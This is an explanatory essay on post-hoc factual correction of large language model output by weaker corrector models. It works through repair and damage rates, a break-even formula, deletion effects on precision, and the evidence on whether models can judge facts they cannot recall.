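# Can a less knowledgeable model safely correct the factual claims of a more knowledgeable one?

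## Correctors, generators and what it means to know less

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer factual questions in fluent prose that mixes true statements with false ones. One remedy is to let a second model read the finished answer and change whatever looks wrong. Researchers call this post-hoc correction, and it changes the text but not the model that wrote it. The model that wrote the answer is the *generator*, and the one that may change it is the *corrector*. A *verifier* only judges whether a claim is true.

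The model available to correct a generator often knows less than the generator does, though a more knowledgeable one would be the obvious choice. A less knowledgeable corrector may still catch real mistakes, but it may also wrongly change claims that were correct. A reader who sees only the final text can't tell which happened.

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, made an early case for small correctors. They trained a corrector with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts) and used it to repair the output of GPT-3, which had roughly 175 billion. On grade-school maths problems, the share of correct programs rose from 36.8% to 45%. However, the corrector saw only incorrect programs in that test, so the result doesn't show whether it would have damaged correct ones. Writing a maths program also depends more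 on skill than on stored facts.

Other papers divide the work further. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon et al., 2023) describes a critic model that identifies what is wrong and a refine model that fixes it, and *FactCorrector* (2026) uses the same division for factual errors. A corrector can do both jobs or rely on a separate verifier to identify the errors.

### One answer, claim by claim

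Suppose someone asks a model who Glover Teixeira is, and it answers, "Glover Teixeira is a Brazilian-born mixed martial artist. He won the UFC light heavyweight title in 2021 and became an American citizen in November 2023." The last date is wrong; Wikipedia gives it as November 2020. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports this error in the output of the search-based chatbot Perplexity AI.

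The answer breaks into six *atomic claims*, short statements that each carry one piece of information. They are that Teixeira comes from Brazil, is a mixed martial artist, won the UFC light heavyweight title, won it in 2021, became an American citizen, and did so in November 2023. Five are true and one is false. Judging whole sentences would be too coarse because the second sentence is mostly right. In ChatGPT's biographies, Min and colleagues counted about 4.4 atomic claims per sentence and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones.

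A corrector that goes through the answer can do any of the following to a claim.

| Claim before | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False | Made true | "November 2023" becomes "November 2020" |
| False | Left as it was | "November 2023" stays |
| False | Replaced by another falsehood | "November 2023" becomes "November 2019" |
| True | Kept | "won the title in 2021" stays |
| True | Made false | "won the title" becomes "challenged for the title but never won it" |
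| True or false | Deleted | The words about citizenship disappear |

If a corrector's training data stopped in early 2020, it would include Teixeira's loss to Jon Jones in a 2014 title fight, so "won" in the fifth row would look like a mistake.

A corrector's *repair rate*, k, is the share of the generator's false claims that it turns into true ones. Its *damage rate*, h, is the share of the generator's true claims that it turns into false ones. Neither rate includes deletions, which need their own count because the usual score can reward them. That score, *factual precision*, is the share of an answer's atomic claims that are true, or that a chosen source supports. The Teixeira answer scores five out of six, or 83%. If a corrector cut the second sentence, precision would rise to 100%, but the answer would lose three true claims along with the false one. Min and colleagues acknowledge that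 their measure rewards a model for leaving things out.

Judgments about whether a chosen source supports a claim are noisy. When Min and colleagues examined thirty of Perplexity AI's unsupported claims, they found that three were annotators' mistakes and one was due to an error in Wikipedia. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the generator, so a damage rate of one or two percent is hard to distinguish from annotator disagreement. Some newer work uses finer labels. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a language model labels each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. The unverifiable label is useful because a claim missing from the source may well be true, and a corrector that rewrites it may remove correct information.

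Correctors also differ in where they get their facts. *Correcting from memory*, or closed-book correction, uses only what the corrector learned in training. *Correcting from evidence* gives it documents to check against. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes one such system, RARR, which retrieves evidence for the generator's claims and minimally edits those that lack support. A model can read a date off a page without having known it beforehand, so knowing less hurts a corrector most when it works from memory.

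Correcting facts is a different task from making an answer politer or safer, even though similar methods are used for both. Welleck and colleagues also had a version of GPT-2, a far smaller model, rewrite GPT-3's text to remove offensive content, and their measure of toxicity fell from 0.182 to 0.025. But a model can recognise an insult without knowing anything about its target, whereas recognising a wrong date takes some knowledge of the subject. Such results, including much of the work on Aligner, a small model trained to rewrite larger models' answers, are therefore weak evidence about factual correction. Post-hoc correction also differs from knowledge editing, in which researchers locate a fact among a model's weights and overwrite it. Such an edit can change every later answer, while a corrector changes only one text and the generator can still repeat the mistake.

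### Ways of knowing less

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) distinguishes storing a fact from being able to recall it. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce the fact when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. It *knows* the fact if it can also answer four questions about it, in two phrasings and from both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and who played their first gig there?). Of 2,150 facts, the smallest model tested from Google's Gemma 3 family, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85%, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98%, but could not directly recall between a quarter and a third of the facts, and still missed 11% to 12% when allowed to reason first.

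So when a strong generator gets a fact wrong, it has often stored the fact but failed to recall it. In principle, a weaker corrector that happens to recall the fact could correct the mistake. There are probably few such cases, because recall fails most on rare facts, which a small model is least likely to have stored.

The simplest way for a model to know less is to hold fewer facts overall. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 93 models of known size up to 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity and found that each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. General ability, by contrast, has improved at a given size. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the number of parameters needed to reach a fixed benchmark score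 halves about every three and a half months. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) likewise found that stored factual knowledge depends more on size than command of language does. So a small corrector built in 2026 can write well and reason decently while holding about as few facts as a small model from 2023, and readers won't be able to tell this from its prose.

The shortfall varies by topic. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which tested recall of scholarly references, predicts that larger models outperform smaller ones mainly on topics that rarely appear in the training data. A weak corrector can check the capital of France as well as a stronger one can, but it is probably worse at checking the month in which a particular fighter took citizenship.

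A corrector's facts can also be older. In September 2026, the model table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page listed a reliable knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for the flagship and February 2025 for the small model, Haiku 4.5. The smaller model could mark as an error anything that changed in the sixteen months between. This gap comes from release schedules and isn't necessarily linked to size. Anthropic has since replaced the line-up, and all four current models are listed with a June 2026 cutoff, but pairing an old corrector with a new generator would bring the problem back.

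The corrector may also know less than the generator in one field but about as much in others. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) compared models on six domains and found that no single model led in all of them. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A ranking by general knowledge can therefore overstate or understate the gap between two models on a particular subject.

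A weaker corrector can improve on a stronger generator from memory only if it knows some things the generator doesn't. Otherwise, whenever the two disagree, either the generator is right or both are wrong. The most that correction from memory can add is the *headroom*, the share of claims on which the corrector is right and the generator is wrong.

Less knowledgeable models do seem to know some things that more knowledgeable ones don't. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) paired models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with models of 7 to 9 billion on fifteen language tasks. Even after the larger models had trained on correct answers, the smaller ones correctly answered about a fifth of the test questions the larger ones missed, or 2.9% of all test questions. Luck accounts for part of that, because each question had few answer options.

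When weaker models correctly answer questions that the best model gets wrong, luck can account for a lot of it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, to fifteen models with no internet access. The best model got 90.5% right, and at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%. On the questions the best model missed, at least one of the other fourteen was right roughly 83% of the time. Fourteen models guessing independently would have reached about 98%, so the result doesn't show whether the other models knew the answers or guessed them. *KWBench* (2026) gives a stronger hint that a weaker model can have knowledge the best one lacks. Its second-best model passed 47 tasks, including 21 that the best one failed. However, those tasks test whether a model spots the problem in a piece of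 professional work, and the results may be different for plain facts.

Li's relation between model size and knowledge can't settle whether large models know everything that small ones do, because Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions on which a smaller model was right and a larger one was wrong. Li treated these questions as ambiguous. Many no doubt are, but they are also the cases in which a smaller model could correct a larger one.

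Mistakes that both models share limit how much a corrector can catch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often pick the same wrong answer, more so when both are accurate. Goel and colleagues saw the same trend across 130 models. Those results come largely from multiple-choice tests, which offer few wrong answers to pick from. On open-ended questions about rare facts, Li found that models from different companies almost never produced the same falsehood. This helps a corrector less than it might seem to, because the two models will disagree on every true claim the corrector has never learned, as well as on the falsehoods they don't share.

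### Why use a weaker corrector at all

One reason to use a smaller model as the corrector is cost. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens (word fragments) that its Opus 5.5 model reads and $20 per million that it writes. Prices for its small Haiku 5.5 model start at $0.10 and $0.50, a fortieth as much. A small enough model can run on a laptop. Someone checking millions of answers may not be able to afford a second pass by a model as large as the generator.

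Limited access is another reason to use a separate corrector. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually can't access its weights, so it can't retrain the model to fix a mistake. It can, however, use its own model to correct the rented model's output. Post-hoc correction needs only the generator's text, which Pan and colleagues count among its attractions.

The third motive comes from AI safety. As models improve, people need ways to check systems that know more than the checkers do. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) note that human overseers face longer and more complex outputs with every model generation. They hope to combine judges who make different mistakes. From 35,613 judgements by 416 people, they concluded that the potential gain is considerable, but that nobody has yet worked out how to achieve it. Correcting a strong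 generator with a weak corrector is a small, measurable version of the same problem. If the strongest models come to know more than any available checker, weaker correctors will be the only option.

### What "safely" means

A corrector works safely if it adds more truth than it removes, and if the amount it removes is acceptable for the intended use. The baseline is always the generator's uncorrected answer.

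Suppose a corrector repairs thirty false claims in a large batch of answers and breaks eighteen true ones. The batch now has twelve fewer false claims, so the first condition holds. (Whether a given rate of repair outweighs a given rate of damage depends on how accurate the generator was to begin with.) That would be good enough for a pub quiz, but it might well not be for a leaflet on drug doses, because the corrector has introduced eighteen errors where the generator had been right, and readers believe the leaflet has been checked. True claims that the corrector deleted are also losses, even though factual precision does not count them.

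The second condition can't come from a formula alone. Min and colleagues give every atomic claim equal weight, which is reasonable for comparing biographies. But someone deciding whether to switch on a corrector has to consider which claims it breaks, because one wrong dose can kill and so matters more than eighteen wrong birthplaces.

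## How many true claims a corrector may break before it does harm

A corrector's effect on factual precision depends on its repair rate, its damage rate and how accurate the generator was to begin with. Take a batch of answers in which a share e of the atomic claims is false. The corrector makes a share k of those false claims true, which adds e·k to precision. The remaining 1 − e of the claims are true, and it makes a share h of them false, which takes away (1 − e)·h. As long as it neither deletes claims nor adds new ones,

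net change in precision = e·k − (1 − e)·h

The earlier batch with thirty repairs and eighteen breakages would fit 1,000 claims with e = 10%, k = 0.3 and h = 0.02, for a gain of 1.2 percentage points. The corrector breaks even when the two terms are equal, at a damage rate of

h = e·k / (1 − e)

Above that rate, the corrector does more harm than good. The limit is usually low because a decent generator makes far more true claims than false ones, so even a small h means many broken claims. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives an equivalent rule, that k must be more than (1 − e)/e times h. That factor is 3 when 75% of the original outputs are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a corrector that breaks more than one in 19 true claims does net harm even if it repairs every error.

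### One corrector, two generators

To repair a false claim, a corrector has to spot the error and then supply the right replacement. Its repair rate, k, is therefore the chance that it spots an error multiplied by the chance that it correctly replaces an error it has spotted. If a corrector spots 60% of errors and replaces half of those correctly, k is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Suppose it also breaks 5% of true claims. Here is what it does to 10,000 claims from each of two generators.

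| | Older generator (e = 20%) | Better generator (e = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| False claims at the start | 2,000 | 500 |
| Spotted | 1,200 | 300 |
| Made true | 600 | 150 |
| Replaced by another falsehood | 600 | 150 |
| True claims at the start | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Made false | 400 | 475 |
| Change in precision | +2 points | −3.25 points |
| Break-even damage rate | 7.5% | about 1.6% |

The corrector is the same in both columns. It helps the older generator but harms the better one, only because the better one gives it fewer errors to find and more true claims to break. At these rates, the corrector starts to do harm once the generator's precision exceeds k/(k + h), or about 86%.

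Even if the corrector correctly replaced every error it spotted, k would double to 0.6 and the better generator would still lose 1.75 points. The damage rate has to come down, and that mostly means fewer false alarms. When a corrector doubts a true date and writes a different one, the new date is almost certain to be false. *MatSciBench* (2025) had models review their own answers to a set of materials-science questions. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was that the model wrongly identified a fault.

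Generators have already moved through a similar range of accuracy. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of real ChatGPT use, puts the share of incorrect claims at 12.9% for GPT-4o and 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, both now superseded. A corrector that fixes 30% of false claims (k = 0.3) could break up to 4.4% of GPT-4o's true claims before doing net harm, but only 1.4% of gpt-5-thinking's. If it broke 3% of true claims, it would raise GPT-4o's accuracy by about 1.3 points and lower gpt-5-thinking's by about 1.5.

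Holding k fixed as the generator improves is probably generous to the corrector. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which are harder to fix. In its maths tests, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. The tests had models review their own reasoning, but something similar seems likely for facts, because the errors a better generator still makes will tend to concern obscure matters, where a less knowledgeable corrector is least able to help. If k halved to 0.15 as e fell from 20% to 5%, the tolerable damage rate would be 0.8%.

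In one *FactCorrector* experiment, a model revised answers using only what it remembered. On a set of Reddit explanations, half of which a model had deliberately written with errors, the originals had a precision of 62% to 78%, depending on which model did the scoring. Revision from memory raised that by 10 to 21 points with all four models tested. On history answers, whose precision typically exceeded 89% before revision, the same method left precision unchanged with one model and lowered it with the other three. The comparison therefore supports the formula but doesn't isolate the effect of e, because the two sets differ in more than their error rates, and *FactCorrector* raises the possibility that the models had seen similar Reddit threads in training.

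### The same formula for self-correction

Researchers who study models revising their own answers had already reached this result in different notation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, define a Confidence Level, CL, as the probability that an answer is right after revision given that it was right before, and a Critique Score, CS, as the probability that it is right after revision given that it was wrong before. They prove that

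accuracy after = accuracy before × CL + (1 − accuracy before) × CS

Substituting 1 − e for accuracy before revision, 1 − h for CL and k for CS, then subtracting 1 − e from both sides, gives a change in accuracy of e·k − (1 − e)·h. The proof uses only the law of total probability, which splits the probability of a correct final answer into the cases where the first answer was right and where it was wrong. The algebra is the same whether or not the reviser also wrote the first answer.

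The reviser's identity does matter for another of their measures. Accuracy after revision is a poor guide to skill at revising. On a maths test, GPT-4 Turbo finished well ahead of Llama 3 8B even though revision had lowered its score and raised Llama's. Yang and colleagues therefore rescale the final accuracy to a position between a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the score of a model that repairs nothing and keeps right answers at a rate equal to its initial accuracy (k = 0 and h = e in the notation here). That is a reasonable worst case for a model checking itself, but a weak corrector could do worse. For a generator at 95% accuracy, the lower bound is 90.25%, and a corrector with k = 0.3 and h = 0.07 would finish below it, at 89.85%.

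Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently derive the break-even rule and use it to decide when a model should keep revising. In their tests on maths and reasoning questions, models with a damage rate above about 0.5% lost accuracy, while the rest held steady or improved.

Running the corrector again doesn't get round the limit. According to *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), by the same team as *Confidence v.s. Critique*, the chance that an answer is right converges over repeated passes to CS/(1 − CL + CS). This equals k/(k + h), the precision at which a single pass breaks even. If every claim had the rates in the table, a generator at 80% would climb towards 86%, while one at 95% would drop to 91.75% after one pass and 89.6% after two, and keep falling towards 86%. The theory assumes that the rates stay constant from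 pass to pass. A corrector may well leave its own earlier edits alone, in which case the decline would stop sooner, but the true claims it had already broken would stay broken.

### Headroom as the ceiling

When a corrector works from memory, e·k can't exceed the headroom, which is the share of claims that the corrector has right and the generator has wrong. In the model pairs that Goel and colleagues tested, the headroom was 2.9% of questions. Even if the smaller models had corrected all of those wrong answers, breaking a little over 3% of the answers that were already right would have cancelled the gain.

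To use headroom, a corrector must also overrule the generator, and it can't tell in advance when doing so will improve the answer. Reitich shows how this can do harm, using 200 grade-school maths problems. Llama 3.2 wrote four answers to each, the first of which served as the baseline, and Qwen 2.5 picked one. Qwen usually kept the baseline when it was listed first, but rejected it far more often when Reitich shuffled the list. Shuffling raised Qwen's correct picks from 13 to 18 on the 28 problems where the baseline was wrong and another answer was right. But on 81 other problems, where the answers differed and none improved on the baseline, correct picks fell from 58 to 48, leaving a net loss of five.

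### Deletions and fresh falsehoods

The formula assumes that the number of claims stays the same. Deletion breaks that assumption, and it can reverse the verdict.

Suppose the corrector in the table deletes every claim it would have rewritten. From the better generator's 10,000 claims, it removes 300 false ones and 475 true ones. That leaves 9,025 true claims and 200 false ones, so precision rises from 95% to 97.8%, even though the reader loses more true claims than false ones. Rewriting would have lowered precision to 91.75%. In general, deletion raises precision whenever the corrector removes a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones, regardless of how accurate the generator was. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for rewriting.

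One remedy is a score that also rewards the amount of true content. *FactCorrector* uses F1@K, which combines precision with the number of supported claims as a fraction of a target K, capped at 1. With K set to 5, the Glover Teixeira answer scores 0.91, and cutting its second sentence lowers the score to 0.57. A plain count of correct claims also works. OpenAI reports this count per response beside its error rates. gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims and GPT-4o averaged 6.8, so the newer model didn't become more precise by giving less information. The lighter gpt-5-main averaged 5.9, so brevity may explain part of its improvement.

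A corrector can look safe or harmful depending on how a study classifies missing claims. In a small user study of thirty corrected answers, *FactCorrector* fixed 67.4% of the false claims and failed to preserve 27.7% of the true ones. If all the unpreserved claims had become false, a corrector with these rates would harm any generator above 71% precision. If they had been dropped, the answers would be shorter but more precise. These outcomes harm a reader differently, and a single "not preserved" figure doesn't show which one occurred.

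Replacing one false claim with another does not change precision. In the table, this happens to 30% of the generator's errors, and the corrector successfully repairs another 30%. *MatSciBench* found that among wrong answers that stayed wrong after review, 28.1% had become a different wrong answer. These edits still matter because someone who sees that the corrector changed a date has a reason to trust the new one. A corrector can also add new claims, which should be counted separately because there is no earlier claim to compare them with.

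### What a correction study has to report

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found no consensus on that question. One obstacle is that comparing scores before and after correction gives only the difference between the number of answers repaired and the number broken. Reitich works through a published result in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 maths problems right, then 183 after reviewing its answers. GPT-4 may have repaired none of its nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or repaired all nine and broken seventeen. The damage rate, meaning the share of right answers broken, was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, while the repair rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

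A small net change can also hide many changes to individual answers. Across five models, review worsened 342 of the *MatSciBench* answers and improved 233, for a net loss of 2.1%. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, which is consistent with review doing harm mainly where the first answer was already right.

A repair rate is also not enough without the damage rate. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of 500 arithmetic problems unaided. It then solved them again with a worked solution from Mistral, which solved 34.6% by itself. Llama fixed 32 of its 81 errors, a repair rate of 40%, but abandoned 114 of its 419 right answers, a damage rate of 27%. The break-even damage rate was 7.6%, so accuracy fell, to 67.4%. This isn't quite post-hoc correction by a weak model, because the stronger model did the rewriting, influenced by the weaker one's work.

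Some tests are designed in a way that lets them measure only one of the rates. The maths test by Welleck and colleagues used only incorrect programs, so e was 100% and h could not be measured. *FactCorrector* includes the opposite case, a hundred claims that are all assumed true, so any change of meaning is suspect. Models revising from memory returned something equivalent to the original for only 17% to 30% of these claims. Both designs are useful, but neither measures the net effect of correction.

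For a factual corrector, then, a study should publish at least the following:

- the generator's precision before correction, and the number of true and false claims behind it;
- how many false claims became true, stayed as they were, or became a different falsehood, and how many true claims survived or became false;
- deletions of true and of false claims, counted separately, plus any claims the corrector added and how many of those are true;
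- the headroom, measured by asking the corrector the same questions without showing it the generator's answer.

Reitich recommends logging the paired outcomes at every step and reporting the counts along with both rates. The counts matter because tolerable damage rates are low. A corrector that breaks none of 190 true claims could still have a true damage rate of 1.6%, the break-even rate for the better generator in the table. The real uncertainty is larger because claims from the same answer tend to go wrong together. Annotators' disagreements are also larger than the effect being measured, so it helps to keep the original labels for claims the corrector left untouched and have annotators focus on the ones it changed.

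Results also need breaking down by type of question. When Qwen 2.5 chose between two of Llama 3.2's answers on 1,319 maths problems, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74%, but it fell by about two points on the 134 problems with the most sentences. Reitich chose sentence count after trying six features, so that split may not replicate. More generally, both rates are specific to the procedure and set of tasks used to measure them. In synthetic arithmetic tests, average rates from a mixed set of problems mispredicted accuracy at individual difficulty levels by an average of 7 points, compared with less than 4 for rates measured at each level. Replacing the generator changes the mix of claims the corrector checks, so anyone who does this should measure k and h again before leaving the corrector on.

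## Judging a claim without being able to recall the answer

A corrector's repair rate and damage rate both depend on how well it judges claims. Many people hope that judging an answer is easier than producing one, and that a model that couldn't have written the right answer might still recognize it. If so, a corrector could know much less than the generator and still flag its mistakes, even if it couldn't supply the right replacements.

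### Grids, programs and dates

For some tasks, a judge can check an answer it couldn't have produced. You can check a completed sudoku by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, even if you could never have solved it, because everything you need is on the page. You can test a program by running it on inputs for which you know the right output. In a maths solution, you can check whether each line follows from the lines before it.

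The claim "Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023" gives the wrong year, but it shows no reasoning to check and looks as sensible as the correct version would. Without documents, a checker can only compare the date with what it remembers, and if it remembered the date it could have answered the question itself. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine tasks, both as solvers and as checkers of each other's answers. Checking helped more with Sudoku, logic problems and maths than with questions of general or scientific knowledge. Their explanation is that checking a knowledge answer takes "essentially the same knowledge" as producing it.

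Judging a fact could still be easier in one way, which is familiar from human memory. Someone who can't bring an actor's name to mind may pick it out of a cast list at once. Language models show a similar pattern. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggle to recall a fact in the opposite direction to the one in the source text. Of the facts GPT-5 had stored, it recalled 82.9% when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But when models had four options to choose from, reverse questions were no harder. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), extra training on a specialised subject cut a model's score on open trivia questions from 65% to 44%, while its scores on multiple-choice tests held steady. (The multiple-choice tests cover different facts, so that comparison is a loose one.)

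A corrector has a harder job than someone with a cast list, though, because it has to judge whether a single date is right without any alternatives to compare it with.

### Sorting a model's own guesses

The earlier evidence on facts was discouraging. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had a model answer each question 128 times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. A verifier then scored every answer, and they discarded the low scorers. Their *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the answers that survive minus the accuracy of all the answers. For a generator f and a verifier g,

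gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where J is average accuracy. If 40% of a model's answers are right, and 50% of the survivors are, the gap is 10 points.

A little algebra shows what a gap of zero means. Suppose a share a of the answers to some question is right, and the verifier keeps a share t of the right answers and a share u of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the survivors is

a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·u)

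which is higher than a only if t is larger than u. So a verifier with no gap keeps wrong answers as readily as right ones.

That is close to what Song and colleagues found when Qwen-2 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters checked their own answers to 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. The largest model answered 41.5% correctly, and its gap was 0.28 points with one way of setting the cut-off and −0.05 with another. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 29.1% correctly, with gaps of 0.79 and −0.05. No model's gap reached one point. The bigger models answered far more questions correctly but were hardly any better at telling which of their own answers were right. Song and colleagues suspect that answering a trivia question correctly depends only on whether the model saw the fact in training, in which case verification would not help.

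Sudoku gave a different result, but only for the largest Qwen-2 model. On four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 8.8% to about 26%, while the smaller models gained essentially nothing. Checking a grid still takes some reasoning, and Song and colleagues think the smaller models couldn't reason well enough to do it. Small models reason better now than they did in 2024, so this matters less than it used to, but a model still has to be able to carry out a check to benefit from it.

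Song and colleagues also had models check each other's answers, using the Qwen-2 and Llama-2 families. For a given generator, the gap grew with the amount of computing used to train the verifier. For a given verifier, it shrank as the generator got stronger, because the remaining errors were harder to detect. Both trends suggest that the gap should be small when a weak verifier checks a strong generator. They note that this pairing could save money but doesn't always produce a positive gap. The trivia result doesn't test this pairing, because the models there checked their own answers.

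The choice of weak verifier also matters. Lu and colleagues found that the more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Checking worked best between models from different families, which counts against the convenient choice of a small model from the generator's own family. They also found that larger verifiers rejected fewer right answers but didn't reliably accept fewer wrong ones. A small corrector is therefore more likely to reject right answers, which is the worse weakness to have because a good generator makes many more true claims than false ones.

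### Recognising facts that a model can't produce

Nobody outside the companies knows how often a given fact appears in a commercial model's training data, so it's hard to tell whether a model never saw a fact in training or saw it and can't recall it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight open models on them. The models came from four families and had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. As training went on, the researchers asked each model what the cure was, whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and whether some wrong candidate was. None of those questions appeared in the training data.

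During training, every model became able to tell the true statement from the false one well above chance while it still almost never produced the cure itself. Most models closed this gap with further training, but the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini never did. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because judging only requires choosing between "true" and "false", while answering requires assembling the answer piece by piece from the model's whole vocabulary. A faint trace of the fact may be enough to judge a statement but not to produce the answer.

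The models forgot in the opposite order. When the researchers continued training them on about a thousand sentences of unrelated facts, the accuracy of their answers collapsed. The accuracy of their verdicts fell more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models.

The third experiment changed the facts. Davidson and colleagues replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence and carried on. The models soon gave the new answer when asked for it. Asked to judge, however, they accepted the new answer and the old one as well. The paper calls this a "multi-verse" state. It isn't very surprising, because none of the new sentences denied the old answer, but real news seldom does that either. Commercial models show traces of the same thing. When asked whether a song had held a certain place in the American singles chart in a certain week, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash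 were worse at rejecting the song from an adjacent week than a random song from the top ten. A corrector in this state can let a stale claim through even though it has learned the newer fact. (A corrector that never learned the newer fact has a different problem, which comes up later.)

Davidson and colleagues tested whether commercial models also learn to judge claims before they can recall the answers. They used records from 2002 to 2024 that the web covers to very different degrees: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers. The models could neither answer nor judge where coverage was thin, could judge but not reliably answer where there was more, and could do both where it was plentiful. They could do both more often for recent events than for old ones, but never fully managed both for lottery numbers from any year.

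NBA games from around 2013 are in the middle. Asked for the final score, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. Shown a score and asked to judge it, the model accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Davidson and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob disagreeing about a game, with Alice right. If they ask the model to judge both scores, it backs Alice alone 70% of the time and Bob alone 2.4%. (Those figures come from multiplying the two rates, so they assume that the model's mistakes about the two scores are independent.)

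So a model can recognise some facts that it can't recall, and a corrector could spot errors about those facts even though it couldn't fix them. This is the best evidence that a less knowledgeable model could safely correct a more knowledgeable one. But settling a dispute between Alice and Bob is much easier than checking a good generator, because half the claims in the dispute are false, while most of a good generator's claims are true.

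If e is again the share of claims that are false, accepting everything gives the right verdict on 1 − e of them. At the NBA rates, GPT 5.4 gives the right verdict on

0.80(1 − e) + 0.88e

When half the claims are false, the model's verdicts are correct 84% of the time, compared with 50% for accepting every claim. When 10% are false, the verdicts are correct 80.8% of the time, compared with 90% for accepting every claim. The verdicts are more accurate than accepting everything only when more than about 18.5% of the claims are false. Davidson and colleagues build the accept-everything baseline into their measure of useful verification, although they report their main results for an even split of true and false claims.

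Out of 1,000 claims from a generator with 95% precision, a verifier with these rates would flag 44 of the 50 false claims and 190 of the 950 true ones. Even if a corrector then repaired all 44 errors, it would do net harm if it also made more than 44 of the 190 true claims false, and it would have no obvious way to distinguish the true claims from the false ones.

### What small models know that large ones don't

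The NBA figures come from a flagship model, and a weak corrector would usually be smaller. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), recall within the Qwen3 family rose from 28% at 0.6 billion parameters to 64% at 14 billion.

Davidson and colleagues looked for facts that only the smaller model knows by comparing commercial models with their smaller versions, which the makers train on the larger models' output, a process called distillation. GPT 5.4 mini correctly answered some questions that GPT 5.4 missed, equal to 7.1% of the number GPT 5.4 got right, or about 3% of all the questions. The smallest version, nano, added none. In Google's Gemini 3 family, the corresponding figures were 5.8% for the middle model and 0.9% for the smallest.

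That 3% is the largest share of questions on which the weaker model could correct the stronger one from memory, and it is almost the same as the 2.9% that Goel and colleagues found with quite different models and questions. Using a weaker model from another company didn't raise the share much, at least for this sort of fact. In Davidson and colleagues' data, GPT 5.4 answered 45% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash answered 62%. GPT 5.4 was right where Gemini was wrong on 3.7% of the share-price questions, 2.4% of the basketball questions and 2.2% of the lottery questions.

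The weaker model, GPT 5.4, did better at judging than at answering. When the two models disagreed and one was right, it was GPT 5.4 in about 15% of disputes over answers and about 30% of disputes over verdicts. Some of that improvement must be luck, since a verdict has only two possible values. The models also made many of the same mistakes. Both accepted the same 17.2% of the false basketball scores, 2.3 times as many as expected if their errors were unrelated.

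Across all three sets of records, judging got worse as the models got smaller.

| Model | Answers correctly | Accepts true statements | Rejects false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

Davidson and colleagues write that distillation widens the gap between verification and generation, from 28 points in GPT 5.4 to 39 in nano. The gap widens because the ability to answer falls faster than the ability to judge, so a wider gap doesn't mean a better verifier. Nano has the widest gap in the table but is useless as a verifier, since it accepted 49% of the true statements and 71% of the false ones.

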